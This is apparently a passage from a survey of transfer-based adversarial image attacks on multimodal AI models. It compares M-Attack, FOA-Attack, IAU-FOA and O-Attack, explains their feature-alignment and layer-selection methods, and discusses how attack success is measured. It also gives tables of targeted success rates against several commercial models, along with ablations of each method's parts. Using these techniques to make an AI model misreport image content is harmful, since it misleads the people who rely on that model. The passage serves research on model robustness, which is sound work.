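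*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* describes an attack that returns to comparing patches at the same position. It computes the similarity at every position, keeps the best 60% and ignores the rest. The paper argues that transport takes too much computation to use at many layers. But transport can match an object that appears in different places in the two images, while this filter can only drop it.

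### Layers beyond the last embedding

CLIP's training compares images with sentences only at the final layer of each encoder, and most attacks have used that layer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, examined whether earlier layers would suit transfer better. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP encoders and two multimodal models, and compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a measure that is high when inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

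Some earlier pairs of surrogate and victim layers scored as more similar than the final pair, as did some earlier pairs of image and text layers within CLIP. This resembles the finding that FDA transfers best from a layer before the output, but Nie and colleagues compared only the last five layers of each model, so these earlier layers are still late ones. Like the layer studies of FDA, the measurement is a correlation.

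Their method, O-Attack, compares the altered image with both target images and target captions at several late layers. To do so, it passes each layer's summary vector through the encoder's final projection, much as Naseer and colleagues reused a transformer's final classifier at every block. The objective rewards high average similarity to the target and penalises variation between surrogates and between altered views of the image.

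When every method used the same three CLIP encoders, O-Attack averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack, which matches random crops using only global features. O-Attack beat the strongest of six baselines by 11.6 points. It differs from FOA-Attack in its use of captions, extra layers and random changes to the surrogates, so these averages don't show how much the extra layers contribute.

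### Judging success when the output is text

A classifier either outputs the target class or does not, but a multimodal model writes a description, which can mention the target along with much else. Jia and colleagues therefore ask the victim to describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as successful if the score exceeds 0.5. The original M-Attack tests used a threshold of 0.3, so their success rates are not comparable with later ones.

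An alternative is to have people choose three keywords for each target image and count the attack as successful if the description matches enough of them. On 100 images, FOA-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 92% when at least one match was required, 76% when two were required and 27% when all three were. The similarity score gave 81% on a sample of the same size, so it is closer to the one-keyword test than to the three-keyword test.

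The similarity score seems to produce few accidental successes. In the 2026 tests by Jia and colleagues, the weakest method averaged a 0.1% success rate on six commercial models.

Untargeted attacks need different measures from targeted ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) counts correct answers that become wrong and, for captions, measures how poorly the text matches the original image. A caption unrelated to both the original image and the target would do well on that measure but fail the targeted ones.

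### Results on commercial models

The table gives targeted success rates from the two papers by Jia and colleagues, with 1,000 image pairs for each victim. The 2025 tests used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, and the 2026 tests used five encoders for all three methods.

| Victim | Tests | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 60.3% | 75.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2025 | 44.8% | 53.4% | – |
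| Claude 3.7 | 2025 | 8.9% | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 30.9% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 82.2% |

In August 2026, the researchers also tested five newer models. IAU-FOA reached 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. Claude was by far the most resistant family in 2025 but one of the least resistant in 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the new surrogates resemble Claude's image encoder more closely or the encoder has changed.

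FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack in 2025 depends partly on a second attempt. When an attack with three clusters failed, the method tried again with five, which requires knowing that the first attempt failed. With GPT-4o as the victim, M-Attack succeeded on 73 of 100 images, and FOA-Attack succeeded on 76 with one attempt and 81 with two. In the 2026 tests, FOA-Attack's average lead over M-Attack on six commercial models was 5 points.

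Local features contribute more in the successor, which weights them ten times as heavily. The researchers removed or replaced one part of IAU-FOA at a time and averaged the results over six commercial models, using 100 pairs of images:

| Version | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.5% |
| No random changes of brightness and colour | 67.5% |
| Global features only | 69.2% |
| Equal weights for the surrogates | 80.0% |
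| Ordinary transport | 81.2% |

Matching local features adds 16 points, but the improved form of transport accounts for only 4 of them. Changing the brightness and colour of the input at each step adds 18 points. Input transformations therefore matter at least as much as the choice of feature loss, as they do with ImageNet classifiers.

The weighting of the surrogates is harder to explain. FOA-Attack gives more weight to encoders on which the loss is falling slowly. IAU-FOA does the opposite, giving more weight to those on which similarity is rising quickly, yet each paper reports a gain from its rule. In the 2026 tests, random weights did slightly better than equal ones (81.7% against 80.0%), so some of the benefit may come from just varying the weights.

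The full method scored higher in this comparison than in the main test, where it averaged 75.0% on the same six models. The researchers had also used 100 pairs and these same models to choose the number of clusters, the weight of the local loss and the transport penalty. An attacker without access to the victim couldn't tune the method this way, so the main results may be somewhat optimistic too.
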